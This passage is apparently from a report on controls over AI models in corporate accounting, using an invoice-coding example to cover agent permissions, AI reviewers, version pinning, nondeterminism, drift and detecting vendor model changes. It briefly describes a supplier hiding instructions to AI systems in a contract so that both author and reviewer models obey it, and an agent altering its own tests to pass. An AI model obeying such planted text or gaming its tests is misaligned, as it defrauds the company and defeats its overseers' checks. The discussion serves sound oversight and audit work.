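Keeping model changes separate from output review goes a little further than PwC's rule that whoever makes a change doesn't approve it. Suppose the finance manager gets approval to lower the confidence cutoff to 0.80 to clear a backlog. Someone else should check the sample of entries that clerks no longer see, because the manager would have to report that their own change was a mistake if the sample showed errors.

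AI developers restrict access to weights mainly to prevent theft, because the file can be worth billions of dollars. When Anthropic tightened security for one of its models in May 2025, it said that two people would have to authorize access to the weights. The fine-tuned weights in our example are worth little to a thief, so the manufacturer should care more about who can replace them. A company can control these permissions separately, for example by letting the whole data team read the weights but requiring two people to install new ones.

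A two-person rule can delay urgent fixes. If an update is miscoding invoices at 3 a.m. and the only other approver is asleep, the bad version keeps running. A sensible exception is to let one person restore a previously approved version, but require two for anything new. The restored version may have known faults, but someone has already accepted them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has a general catalogue of security controls that includes separation of duties, restrictions on who may make changes, and "dual authorization", under which a change takes effect only when two people approve it. In August 2025 NIST proposed control overlays for AI systems, which select controls from the catalogue and adapt them to a particular use. The proposal covered five uses, including fine-tuning a predictive model, running a single AI agent and running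 several agents together. NIST assumes that most of the controls a company needs for AI already exist, and for access rights that seems about right, because a permission works the same way whether the file holds formulas or model weights.

### Whose rights an agent uses

Access control gets harder when the editor is an AI system. An agent can now edit a spreadsheet, rewrite a prompt or start a training run on somebody's instructions. If the finance manager tells an agent to "fix the freight problem", it might reword the prompt, add examples to the training data and lower the threshold within ten minutes. A company that divided those rights among three people has to decide which of the rights the agent should have.

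A company could run the agent under the manager's account. This prevents the agent from doing anything the manager couldn't, but the log records every action as the manager's. If an entry is wrong, an investigator can't tell whether a person or the agent made it.

Many automated systems use a shared service account, which belongs to no one person. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that such accounts can weaken the audit trail. They may also give people rights they were never meant to have. If the shared account can edit the agent's prompt, a purchasing assistant who can send the agent requests can change the prompt by asking the agent to do it.

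It is probably best to give each agent its own identity and record who asked for each action. The agent should be able to do only what both it and that person have permission to do. The purchasing assistant's request would then fail because the assistant isn't allowed to edit prompts. A request from the controller would also fail if it were outside the agent's job.

KPMG recommends treating agents as privileged users. They should have only the rights their tasks require, their actions should be traceable, and people should be able to intervene or shut them down. KPMG also suggests that companies ask who can create or modify agents, and how that authority is approved and monitored. This matters because anyone who can rewrite an agent's instructions can indirectly use all its rights.

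The more serious problem is segregation of duties. KPMG points out that a workflow with several agents can combine traditionally separate jobs into one process. One agent drafts a change to the prompt, another tests it, a third approves it, and a coordinating agent passes the work along. If one employee set up all of the agents and wrote their instructions, the arrangement is closer to one person doing all three jobs than to three separate roles.

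A simple rule would count an agent and the person who directs it as the same person. If the data team's agent writes a training script, nobody who directed the agent can be the script's independent approver, even though no human wrote any of it. The approver also needs separate control over any agent that helps with the review.

### Whether one AI can check another

Companies will want AI reviewers because agents produce changes faster than people can read them. If an agent proposes 60 edits a day and each takes ten minutes to review carefully, the reviewer needs ten hours a day. A person with that workload will start approving edits without reading them, and may then be a worse reviewer than a competent machine.

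COSO calls for independent validation of AI-related changes and says that a human or an automated process can do it. It also lists comparing the outputs of independent AI models as one check, but it is hard to decide when two models are independent.

Suppose an agent makes 200 edits a year, ten of them bad, and a reviewer catches 90% of the bad ones. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the agent's, about one bad edit a year gets through. Now suppose the reviewer is a second copy of the same model, and five of the ten bad edits occur because both copies misread the equipment policy in the same way. The reviewer passes all five. It still catches 90% of the other five, so five or six bad edits get through in total.

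KPMG makes the same point about agents that use a shared model. People on a team tend to see things differently, which provides a natural check, but a flaw in a shared model can affect every agent at once. An agent may also accept another agent's faulty output because checking it is outside its own task, or it may generate a justification for the faulty output.

Using another vendor's model as the reviewer should help, but it is uncertain how much. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models may make some of the same mistakes. They can also read the same misleading document. If a supplier hides an instruction to AI systems in a contract, both the author and the reviewer may follow it. Segregation of duties normally makes fraud harder because a dishonest employee has to persuade a colleague to join in, but here the fraudster only has to write one text that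 works on both models.

A fixed test avoids some of these problems. The known answers for the accountant's 3,000 invoices don't depend on the author's reading of the equipment policy, and the wording of the proposed change can't affect how the test is marked. The test is independent only while the author can't edit the invoices or see the answers, so the test set and the program that marks it need their own access controls. An agent told to get a version through its tests should not be able to change the tests.

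This suggests that the manufacturer should add an AI reviewer to read every proposed change and flag unusual ones, which would have helped when a prompt suddenly mentioned the company's owner. The AI reviewer should not approve changes. Those within the controller's plan should still be approved by passing the fixed tests, and a person should still decide on everything else. If that person can't keep up with 60 edits a day, the company can have the agent combine them into one weekly release.

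## Relying on an earlier test when nothing seems to have changed

Suppose the manufacturer's access controls work, and its logs show that nobody has changed the invoice model since the January validation. The following January, the auditor could repeat every test, or could reason that a system that worked last year and hasn't changed still works. Auditors already reason this way about ordinary software. They call it benchmarking, a term unrelated to the benchmark scores that AI developers publish.

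### The auditor's inference

In AS 2201, the PCAOB allows benchmarking for controls that are entirely automated, because they don't depend on a person remembering to carry them out. The auditor can skip last year's specific tests if all of the following are true:

- The control passed when the auditor last tested it. That test is the baseline.
- The general IT controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective, and the auditor keeps testing them.
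- The auditor has verified that the control has not changed since the baseline.

*Develop an Effective SAP Automated Controls Benchmarking Strategy*, by Toshkoff and Sacramone, two consultants at Protiviti, gives another invoice example. Many companies use SAP's accounting software to compare each supplier invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received, and to block the invoice if the difference exceeds a set tolerance. In the first year, a tester records the tolerance, then tries one invoice that should pass and one that should fail. In the second and third years, a tester only checks that the tolerance is the same. Toshkoff and Sacramone recommend repeating the full test every three years and warn that companies usually can't benchmark controls in high-risk areas such as revenue.

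An unchanged program can still give wrong results if it relies on something that did change. The PCAOB's example is a program that calculates interest income from a table of rates. If someone enters 5.5% in the table instead of 5%, the company records $110,000 of interest on a $2 million loan instead of $100,000, and an auditor who checks only the program won't find the error.

The PCAOB considers a control better suited to benchmarking if the auditor can match it to a defined program, the program seldom changes, and a reliable report shows when programmers compiled the version in use. Purchased software is often a good candidate because many vendors don't let customers change the source code.

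The auditor also has to renew the baseline from time to time. The PCAOB sets no fixed period. When to renew it depends on the strength of the IT controls, changes to the program, the auditor's other tests, how much damage an error would do, and whether the business has changed in a way that affects the control.

### Why spreadsheets rarely qualify

An auditor can't automatically rely on an earlier test of a spreadsheet. When a clerk pastes in the invoices and somebody copies the total into the ledger, the process is partly manual, and the auditor has to test it that way. General IT controls also often don't cover the shared drive where the file is stored.

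The protected folder, the locked formula and a direct import into the ledger would probably bring the manufacturer closer to the point where its auditor could rely on an earlier test. The auditor would then have general controls to test and could compare this year's formula with last year's. The auditor would also need to compare the list of equipment makers with last year's, because the formula depends on that list as an interest calculation depends on its rate table.

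### Three versions of the invoice model

How much a company can rely on an earlier test of an AI model when nothing seems to have changed depends on how it runs the model. It might download an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights), fine-tune it once and run it on its own machines. It might call a vendor's hosted model by a general label rather than a specific version. Or it might retrain its own model every month.

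| | Fixed open weights, run in-house | Hosted model, general label | Model retrained monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the January test covered | The version still in use | Whichever version answered that day | A version the company has since replaced |
| General IT controls | The company can test them all | The vendor operates some of them | The company can test them, including those over training |
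| Evidence of no change | File fingerprints, settings and logs | Nothing the company can produce alone | None, because the weights did change |
| Can the auditor rely on January? | Probably, for a limited time | No | No |

The PCAOB's reasoning about purchased software depends on program changes being a remote possibility. A hosted model doesn't meet that condition because, although the customer can't alter it either, the vendor can change it at any time.

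In the monthly case, the auditor may still be able to benchmark the program that checks each new version of the model. This program marks the version's answers against the accountant's key and blocks the version if it makes too many errors. It is ordinary software and seldom changes. The test invoices and pass marks serve as its rate table, so the auditor would have to check them each year, including the 25% of the invoices that the accountant replaces every three months.

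Even in the best case, an earlier test gives the auditor less assurance about the model than about ordinary software. One passing and one failing invoice are enough to test SAP's tolerance, because the software applies the same rule to every invoice. The January test of the model estimated a 3% error rate on invoices like last year's. If nothing has changed, the auditor can still rely on that estimate, but it is as uncertain as it was in January.

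### What a fingerprint of the weights proves

For the model run in-house, the company can show that the weights are the same in December as in January by checking that their cryptographic hash has not changed. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 64 characters long for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same string.

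This is better evidence than a compilation date, and better than most companies have for their spreadsheets. Hashing the invoice spreadsheet would not help, because the hash changes whenever a clerk pastes in new rows, even if the formula stays the same.

A hash of the weights doesn't detect changes to the prompt, the confidence cutoff or the contracts in the document store, but the company can hash those too. The serving software should also compute the hash of the weights as it loads them, because the live system can load a different file even if the approved one is unchanged.

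Some changes, such as a switch to a different type of graphics chip, are harder to capture. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a system that reads documents about medical devices and judges whether they meet a requirement. On one type of chip, the system reproduced all 776 judgments exactly, even on another machine and another day. On a different type of chip, with the same weights, software and settings, 34 of the 776 verdicts changed.

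Rebuilding a search index can also change what a search returns. Suzuki built the same index twice from identical data with the default settings of Elasticsearch, a popular search program, and 3 of 33 queries returned different results. In the manufacturer's system, a rebuild could give the model a different contract before it codes the invoice.

The company needs a hash or a record for every configuration item, and it should keep the contents of each item too. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) notes that a hash can show that something changed, but explaining the change requires the underlying data.

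### Whether an unchanged model repeats itself

Benchmarking assumes that an unchanged program gives the same output for the same input. Excel does this, apart from a few functions such as its random number generator, but language models often give different answers to the same question even when the model hasn't changed.

Part of the reason is deliberate randomness. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks among them at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which ought to make the output repeatable.

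An AI model often gives different answers to the same prompt even when the model hasn't changed. The AI company Thinking Machines showed this in September 2025 in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Its researchers gave an open model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

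The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A server handles several users' requests together, and the size of that batch affects how it splits up the sums. The model's calculations for one request can therefore vary slightly with how busy the server is. This usually doesn't change the answer, but when two tokens are almost equally likely it can decide which one the model picks.

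Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate test on a smaller model, the fix slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42. Open-source serving software has since adopted the idea, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes, so a company that runs its own model can use it.

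### Measurements on financial work

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested five models on questions about annual reports, short client messages and database queries. They ran each task 16 times per setting, for a total of 480 runs. At temperature zero, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave identical answers every time. A model with 120 billion parameters did so only 12.5% of the time.

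They conclude that large models are unsuitable for regulated financial work. That seems too strong, because Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers from a model almost twice as large by changing only how it ran. The serving software is a more likely explanation for inconsistent answers than model size. Sixteen identical runs also provide limited reassurance, since they are compatible with a true rate of identical answers as low as about 81%.

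Sorting text into categories is closer to what the invoice model does. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, gave three OpenAI models a range of finance and accounting tasks 50 times each, using a different random seed every time. Asked whether a sentence was forward-looking, two of the models gave the same answer in all 50 runs for more than 92% of sentences. The models were less consistent when sorting central bank statements into several categories, and the weaker models' earnings forecasts varied a good deal. The manufacturer's model chooses among many accounts, so it would probably be less consistent than those two models were on forward-looking sentences.

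Those models are now old. In October 2026 Suzuki tested newer ones through 14 commercial services, sending each service 70 requests five times a day for two days. Twelve of the 14 changed their verdict on at least one request. The table gives some of the results for the first day, with Suzuki's own system for comparison:

| Model and service | Verdict changed | Cited passages changed | Any text changed |
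|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, run by Suzuki | 0 of 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 |

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't work for many current models. Eight of the 14 services rejected the setting, and four accepted it but ignored it. Telling the models to reason less made things worse in seven of the eight services where Suzuki tried it.

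Testing Gemini 3.8 Flash on a single day would have missed a change in its verdicts. The model gave the same verdict all five times on each day, but on one or two requests the verdict differed between the two days.

These rates are probably too high for invoices, because Suzuki's requests involved long documents and some hard judgments. Suzuki also works for the company that built the repeatable system, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the result. But the comparison within that system is hard to dismiss. With the repeatable calculations turned off and eight senders making requests at once, Gemma's verdict changed on 5 of the 70 requests. With the calculations on, no verdicts changed, and the run took 18% longer.

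Checking only the final answer can also miss differences in how a model reached it. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 work through each of 100 invented financial cases three times, using tools to look things up. Their decisions agreed 94% to 95% of the time, but the lookups behind them, including inputs and results, agreed only 45% to 52% of the time. In one case, Sonnet reached the same decision all three times, although in one run it searched for earlier fixes under a slightly different name and missed a relevant record that it found in the other two.

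After an update, an AI model may reach the same decision but cite different evidence for it, and an auditor who sees only the decision would call the model stable. The change matters most where management relies on the model's stated evidence as well as its answer, for example when the model cites a contract as the reason for treating a purchase as equipment.

### Variation and error

Whether a model repeats or changes its answers doesn't show whether they are accurate. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) sorts answers by consistency and accuracy, and points out that checks for agreement can't detect an answer that is consistently wrong.

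Consistent errors are likely to do more damage to the manufacturer's accounts than random ones. Suppose 40 of the 4,000 monthly invoices change accounts at random from one run to the next. Some move from repairs to equipment and others move from equipment to repairs, so much of the effect on profit cancels out. If the model miscodes 25 equipment purchases as repairs every time, the errors don't offset each other, and $500,000 a month goes to the wrong account.

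A popular remedy is to run the model several times and take the most common answer. Wang and Wang found that three to five runs make the results much more consistent. However, voting improves accuracy only on invoices the model usually codes correctly. If the model codes an invoice correctly 70% of the time, a majority vote over five runs raises that to about 84%. If it codes an invoice wrong 70% of the time, the vote raises the error rate to about 84%.

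Human reviewers vary too. Wang and Wang compared the models with financial experts who had rated the tone of the same sentences. The models were more consistent than the experts on over half the sentences and less consistent on fewer than 9%. Their repeated answers matched at least 96.8% of the time, even on sentences on which the experts disagreed. This consistency is useful if a company wants similar invoices to get similar treatment, but it is not evidence that the model's answers are correct.

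Reasonable assurance doesn't require a model to give identical answers each time, and human clerks don't do that either. A company can also keep a record of the model's outputs, so it can check what was posted without running the model again.

The auditor does lose an easy way to check for changes, though. With a repeatable model, the company can rerun the 3,000 January test invoices in December, and any different answer means something in the system has changed. If 1% of answers vary by chance, about 30 will differ even if nothing has changed. Anything from 20 to 40 would be normal, so a change that affected five invoices would go unnoticed.

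Finding out whether a model gives repeatable answers also takes more than a couple of runs. In Khatchadourian's illustration, a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only 43% of the time.

### When the invoices change and the model doesn't

Even a repeatable model can get worse while every hash stays the same, which is called drift. The PCAOB described a similar problem long before accountants used language models. One reason it gives for renewing a baseline is that a control may assume a file contains only positive amounts. If someone starts posting credits, which are negative, the control stops working even though nobody has changed it.

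The manufacturer's spreadsheet has this flaw. Suppose the company returns a $20,000 machine and gets a credit note for −$20,000. That is below the $5,000 cutoff, so the formula records the credit under repairs. The returned machine stays on the balance sheet, and recorded repair costs are $20,000 too low. Twelve such returns in a year would overstate profit by $192,000 after depreciation.

A language model might well handle the credit note correctly, since it can read the word "credit", so it may be less brittle than the formula here. But anyone who reads the formula can work out what it will do with a negative number, whereas the accountant would have to test the model on some credit notes to find out.

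In an example from COSO, an AI system estimated expenses from past invoices so that the company could record costs before the bills arrived. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system didn't recognize the new pattern and failed to record the monthly expense. Accountants found the omission when they compared the month's figures with what they expected. The omission delayed the month-end close and contributed to an adjustment the following month.

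Comparing versions would not have prevented this, because there was only one version. The company added alerts for changes in billing patterns, a review by the controller at each close, and limits above which it investigates unexplained differences. The alerts are the most interesting because they are triggered by changes in the invoices rather than in the model. The manufacturer could do something similar by flagging new suppliers, new invoice layouts and the first credit note from any supplier.

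COSO also suggests watching the model's confidence scores. If 700 invoices a month normally fall below the 0.90 cutoff and the number jumps to 1,000, something has probably changed. This check won't catch errors made with high confidence, which are quite possible when a familiar supplier's invoice looks the same but now means something different.

### Two bad periods in a row

Once a company measures drift, it has to decide how much should trigger action. In COSO's forecasting example, the company acts only after two misses in a row.

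Waiting for a second consecutive breach avoids many false alarms. Say a healthy model breaches its limit by chance in 5% of months. A company that reacts to every breach would have a false alarm about once every 20 months. If it waits for two in a row, it would have one about every 35 years, assuming the months are independent.

Waiting for two breaches in a row lets errors build up when the problem is real. If drift is bad enough to cause a breach in 60% of months, the first breach appears in less than two months on average, but two in a row take about four and a half. By then, at $500,000 a month, the manufacturer would have put about $2.2 million in the wrong account. After depreciation, that would understate profit by around 4.4%, not far below the likely materiality threshold of 5%.

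The two-month rule suits sales forecasts better than invoice coding. One missed forecast may just reflect an odd month, and the actual sales figures eventually show the size of the error without extra checking. An accountant has to look for miscoded invoices because no later figures reveal them in the same way. The manufacturer would do better to investigate after one bad month and use the two-month rule only to decide whether to retrain.

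### Annual validation or continuous monitoring

COSO wants risk assessment, change control and monitoring of generative AI to be continuous or becoming so, because models, prompts and data can change often. If a fault that misplaces $500,000 a month is equally likely to start at any time of year, an annual validation will find it after six months on average, when it has misplaced $3 million. A monthly check that catches it on the first try would find it after about two weeks on average.

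But monitoring finds errors only after the model has made them, and in the manufacturer's system most entries go straight to the ledger. In COSO's case of the missing expense, monitoring worked, but the company still had to make an adjustment. Validating a version before release can keep a bad one from posting anything.

This objection is less serious than it seems, because a company can correct its ledger. Investors need it to find the error before it publishes the accounts. A monthly check leaves time for that during most of the year, but a fault that begins in the last week of December may not show up until the accounts are nearly finished. The manufacturer should therefore check a larger sample just before each reporting date.

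Monitoring can also miss a slow decline in a model's performance. COSO therefore also recommends separate evaluations, such as periodically testing the model on historical and hypothetical cases. It adds, correctly, that monitoring systems need monitoring too, although a company can't keep adding layers indefinitely.

The spreadsheet controls support the same conclusion. PwC includes overall analytics in its twelve controls but not in the five basic ones. A company that dropped change control because it had a good dashboard would fall below that basic minimum.

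The manufacturer could also stop some errors before they reach the ledger. COSO lists comparing a model's output with a fixed rule as a validation method, and the company already has a fixed rule in its old spreadsheet. It could correct the formula for credit notes, run it on every invoice, and hold any invoice for which the formula and the model give different results until a clerk checks it. The formula would be wrong about some of these invoices, but it wouldn't drift as the model could, and its hash would be easy to check.

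## Updates made by the vendor

Unlike most purchased software, a hosted AI model can change without the customer installing anything, so an auditor can't rely on an old test of it. The manufacturer sends an invoice to the vendor's computers and gets back an account and a score. The manufacturer is still responsible for the entry in its ledger, so it needs a way to control a system it can't inspect.

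### Outside providers under Section 404

Companies have long paid outsiders to do accounting work such as payroll. Under AS 2201, if a provider's service is part of a company's information system, it is also part of the company's internal control. The PCAOB calls such a provider a service organization, and the company's auditor can get evidence about its controls in three ways:

- The provider's own auditor, called the service auditor, tests the controls and issues a report. The report has to include the tests, their results and an opinion on whether the controls worked over a stated period. A report that only describes the controls is not evidence that they work.
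- The company's auditor tests the company's own checks on the provider, such as recomputing selected items or comparing the provider's output with source documents.
- The company's auditor tests the controls at the provider.

A company with a float of $900 million is unlikely to get a large AI vendor to give its auditor access. Testing the company's own checks is more promising because it requires nothing from the vendor. If a clerk recodes a sample of invoices every month, the auditor can test that work. The clerk has to keep repeating the check because a clean sample in March is weak evidence about the model in use in November, which the vendor may have updated since.

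If there is a service auditor's report, the company's auditor checks which services and dates it covers. Some reports also state that the provider's controls are sufficient only if customers apply certain controls themselves. The company's auditor then has to check that the company applies them. For example, an AI vendor might assume that customers choose a fixed version of the model.

The period covered by the report on the provider's controls often doesn't match the company's fiscal year. If the report covers the year to September 30 and the company's year ends on December 31, nobody has tested the controls for the last three months. When the gap is significant, the auditor has to ask management whether it knows of any changes in the provider's controls, for example from the provider's notices, new contract terms, differences in the data it receives, or errors. If the risk is high enough,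 the auditor looks for more evidence and may contact or visit the provider.

This procedure depends on management noticing changes. When a payroll provider makes a mistake, employees complain, but an AI vendor's customer may truthfully answer that it knows of no changes, because the vendor announced none and the entries looked normal.

### What a vendor's report is worth

US accountants issue two common kinds of SOC (System and Organization Controls) report on service providers. SOC 1 reports cover controls that matter for customers' financial reporting, so auditors want this kind for Section 404. SOC 2 reports cover security and, if the provider chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether the system processes data completely and accurately.

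AI vendors mostly advertise SOC 2 reports. They generally show the full text only to customers who agree to keep it confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether any report covers changes in how a model behaves.

Even a good service auditor's report might not help the manufacturer much in judging how an update will handle its invoices. Suppose the auditor picks 25 software updates and finds that an independent engineer approved every one. This is evidence that the vendor follows its own procedure, but the vendor's engineers don't know the manufacturer's equipment policy and have never tested an update on its invoices. The manufacturer should use the report as evidence about change control and still run its own tests. The Federal Reserve advises banks to do the same with vendors' models, although its guidance excludes generative AI.

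### Pinned versions and notice

The simplest protection is to pin the version, which means calling the model by the exact name of one release. For Anthropic's older models, a name with a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, identifies one release, while the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the latest dated one. From the 4.6 generation on, the names have no date but are still pinned, so an accountant who sees claude-sonnet-4-6 in the settings could easily think it points to the latest release.

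A pinned version lasts only until the vendor withdraws it. The minimum notice periods, according to OpenAI's deprecation page in November 2026 and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, are:

| Vendor and type of model | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialized variants and image models | 3 months |
| OpenAI, preview models | Can be as short as 2 weeks |
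| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days |

OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic tells customers who use its models through a cloud platform to check which dates apply to them rather than wait for an email.

Sixty days' notice is short for a finance department. The manufacturer's trial of a new version alone takes two months, so the company would have to start the trial on the day the notice arrives to finish before the old version disappears.

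Customers can also get less notice than they expect. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, although OpenAI promises six for generally available models, and the page doesn't explain the difference. One complaint on OpenAI's developer forum is that the shutdown came "without required notice". OpenAI did give exactly six months' notice for GPT-5.

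The January date is awkward for a company whose year ends on December 31. If the company switches in December, the new version will have run for only a few weeks by year-end, but the auditor needs evidence that the controls worked for a sufficient period. If it waits until the new year, it has two weeks to switch while its accountants are closing the books.

Vendors also withdraw tools that customers use for their own controls. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation dashboard and for a feature that stored reusable prompts. A company that kept its test set and approved prompt there had to move both. Keeping the master copies in-house from the start would be safer.

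OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning. Organizations that had never used it lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers can't start new training jobs after January 6, 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying models. If the manufacturer were using this service, it would have to stop its planned weekly retraining in January.

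### What a contract can add

COSO suggests that companies may need vendors to notify them of changes, or independent verification. The contract should define a change broadly enough to include the weights, their numerical precision, hidden instructions, content filters and the serving software. Otherwise a vendor could alter the model's answers without breaking its promise not to change the model.

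A mid-sized manufacturer probably can't negotiate this with OpenAI. It might succeed with a small firm that sells invoice software built on OpenAI's model. But that firm is also OpenAI's customer, and it can't give six months' notice of a shutdown if OpenAI gave it three.

In one of COSO's cases, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in suppliers' contracts. A vendor's update to the text-recognition software made the results worse. The team caught this in its quarterly monitoring and restored the old version within 24 hours, but with quarterly checks a bad update could run for nearly three months before anyone notices. Restoring the old version also requires that it still be available, and it may not be for customers of a hosted model.

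### Six weeks of faults at Anthropic

A customer can pin a version and still get worse answers, because the vendor can break the software that runs the model. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described how this had happened to Claude over the previous six weeks, although Anthropic had not intended to change any model.

On August 5, Anthropic's system began misrouting about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the problem much worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on August 31. Some customers were affected more than others because their follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server.

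On August 25, Anthropic also misconfigured some servers, which occasionally made the model produce very unlikely text, such as Thai characters in an English answer. It reversed that change on September 2.

The remaining fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes discarded the most likely next token, and it added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug. PwC's documentation control is supposed to prevent the same mistake in spreadsheets, where people delete an odd-looking correction from a formula without knowing why it was added.

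Anthropic tests its software changes and tries them on a small group first, but its tests didn't show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. According to Anthropic's status report, *Model output quality* (2025), 38 days passed between the start of the first fault and the company's announcement on September 12 that it had identified the causes.

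Pinning Sonnet 4 would not have protected a customer, since the name and presumably the weights stayed the same. The manufacturer might not have noticed the fault. With 0.8% of requests sent to the wrong server, and if each of those had a 10% chance of getting a different account, the fault would change about three of the manufacturer's 4,000 invoices a month.

The stray Thai characters would be easier to catch, because the invoice model is allowed to return only an account and a score, and the ledger system can reject anything else. This check takes almost no work, but it won't catch a faulty server that returns a valid but wrong account.

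### Detecting a change from the answers

Researchers have built cheap tests that show whether a hosted model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months, asking each model for one token and its probabilities for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking a model hourly for a year would cost about $0.14.

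The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. All but three were in open-weight models that other companies host. The researchers asked some of the hosts about the changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The researchers therefore couldn't tell how many of the 37 were new models and how many were new chips or software.

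The study found no changes in the 19 models at OpenAI, but it tracked them for a combined total of only 6.9 years. If changes are independent, finding none in that time is still compatible with about one change every 28 months. The study did find a change in GPT-4o hosted on Microsoft's Azure, so a result for one host may not apply to another.

Only 23% of the models the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors, return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the text of the answer. The test uses short inputs for which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first words. Small rounding differences can then change which word the model picks, so it gives both over several tries, even at temperature zero. A slight change to the model usually breaks the tie,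 and one word then dominates the answers.

They monitored 53 hosted models this way for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which on January 29 had started sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. The original name includes a version number, so a customer could reasonably have thought the model was pinned. Anyone who read the host's change log would have known about the switch, and someone at the manufacturer should be responsible for reading its vendor's change log.

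An accountant can't tell from these tests whether a change matters. A new chip might set off the alarm in much the same way as an update that miscodes equipment, even if the chip doesn't change which account any invoice is assigned to. The alarm is therefore a reason to run the fixed test set.

The manufacturer could also run the fixed test every night. With 3,000 invoices averaging 1,000 tokens each, the test would use about 1.1 billion tokens a year. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost $1,100, far less than the $20,000 that goes to the wrong account when the model miscodes one average machine. The cheaper alarms make more sense for a company with dozens of uses to monitor.

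A nightly test would probably have missed Anthropic's routing fault for more than three weeks, then shown it clearly once it worsened, provided the test ran while the misrouting rate was high. If chance alone changes about 30 of the 3,000 answers, misrouting 0.8% of requests would change two or three more, too few to distinguish from noise. Misrouting 16% would change 48 more.

### When only some requests go to another model

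A dishonest host could create the same difficulty on purpose by sending some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that when a substitute answered 20% of requests, an earlier statistical test flagged the mixture only about 5% of the time, roughly as often as it would flag the advertised model alone.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a method that works better. An auditor collects 200 answers and uses a copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each one is. Honest hosts use different settings, which make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the method first corrects for that. It then counts the answers that still look very unlikely to have come from the advertised model.

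The researchers tested the method on 26 honest services, each offering one of two open models, and no service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. When a substitute model answered 10% of the requests, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the method never caught it, even with 400 requests. Each test costs less than $0.16 in API charges.

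The auditor needs the advertised model's weights, so customers of Claude or GPT can't use this method. They have to rely on what the vendor tells them and on their own test invoices. Anthropic says it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand, time of day or server load.

### Running the model in-house

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines decides when the model changes. It can keep the January version through year-end, even if the vendor withdraws it, and can check the fingerprint of the weights at any time. The auditor can test the controls over the server directly, without a service auditor's report.

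A company that runs the model on its own server also takes on the vendor's problems. Anthropic's faults were in routing, configuration and compiled code, and the company's software can fail in similar ways, probably with far fewer people to find the cause. If one engineer trains the model, installs it and maintains the server, the company also loses the segregation of duties it needs.

Security patches change the serving software, so installing one invalidates the company's baseline. Delaying a patch to keep the baseline valid would leave the system exposed to an intruder, who could alter the model, the prompt and the logs together. The company should install each patch on a copy, run the 3,000 test invoices and then switch over, which might take an afternoon.

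COSO points out that a company running a vendor's AI in-house still has limited knowledge of how the vendor trained it.

A customer that rents an open-weight model from a host gives up much of the control that makes open weights attractive. Most of the suspected changes in the 2025 monitoring study were in hosted open-weight models. Of the 37 services that *API-TAIL* examined, ten compressed the weights heavily, added their own instructions or ignored the customer's temperature setting. Moving the same model from one host to another is therefore a change that the manufacturer should test.

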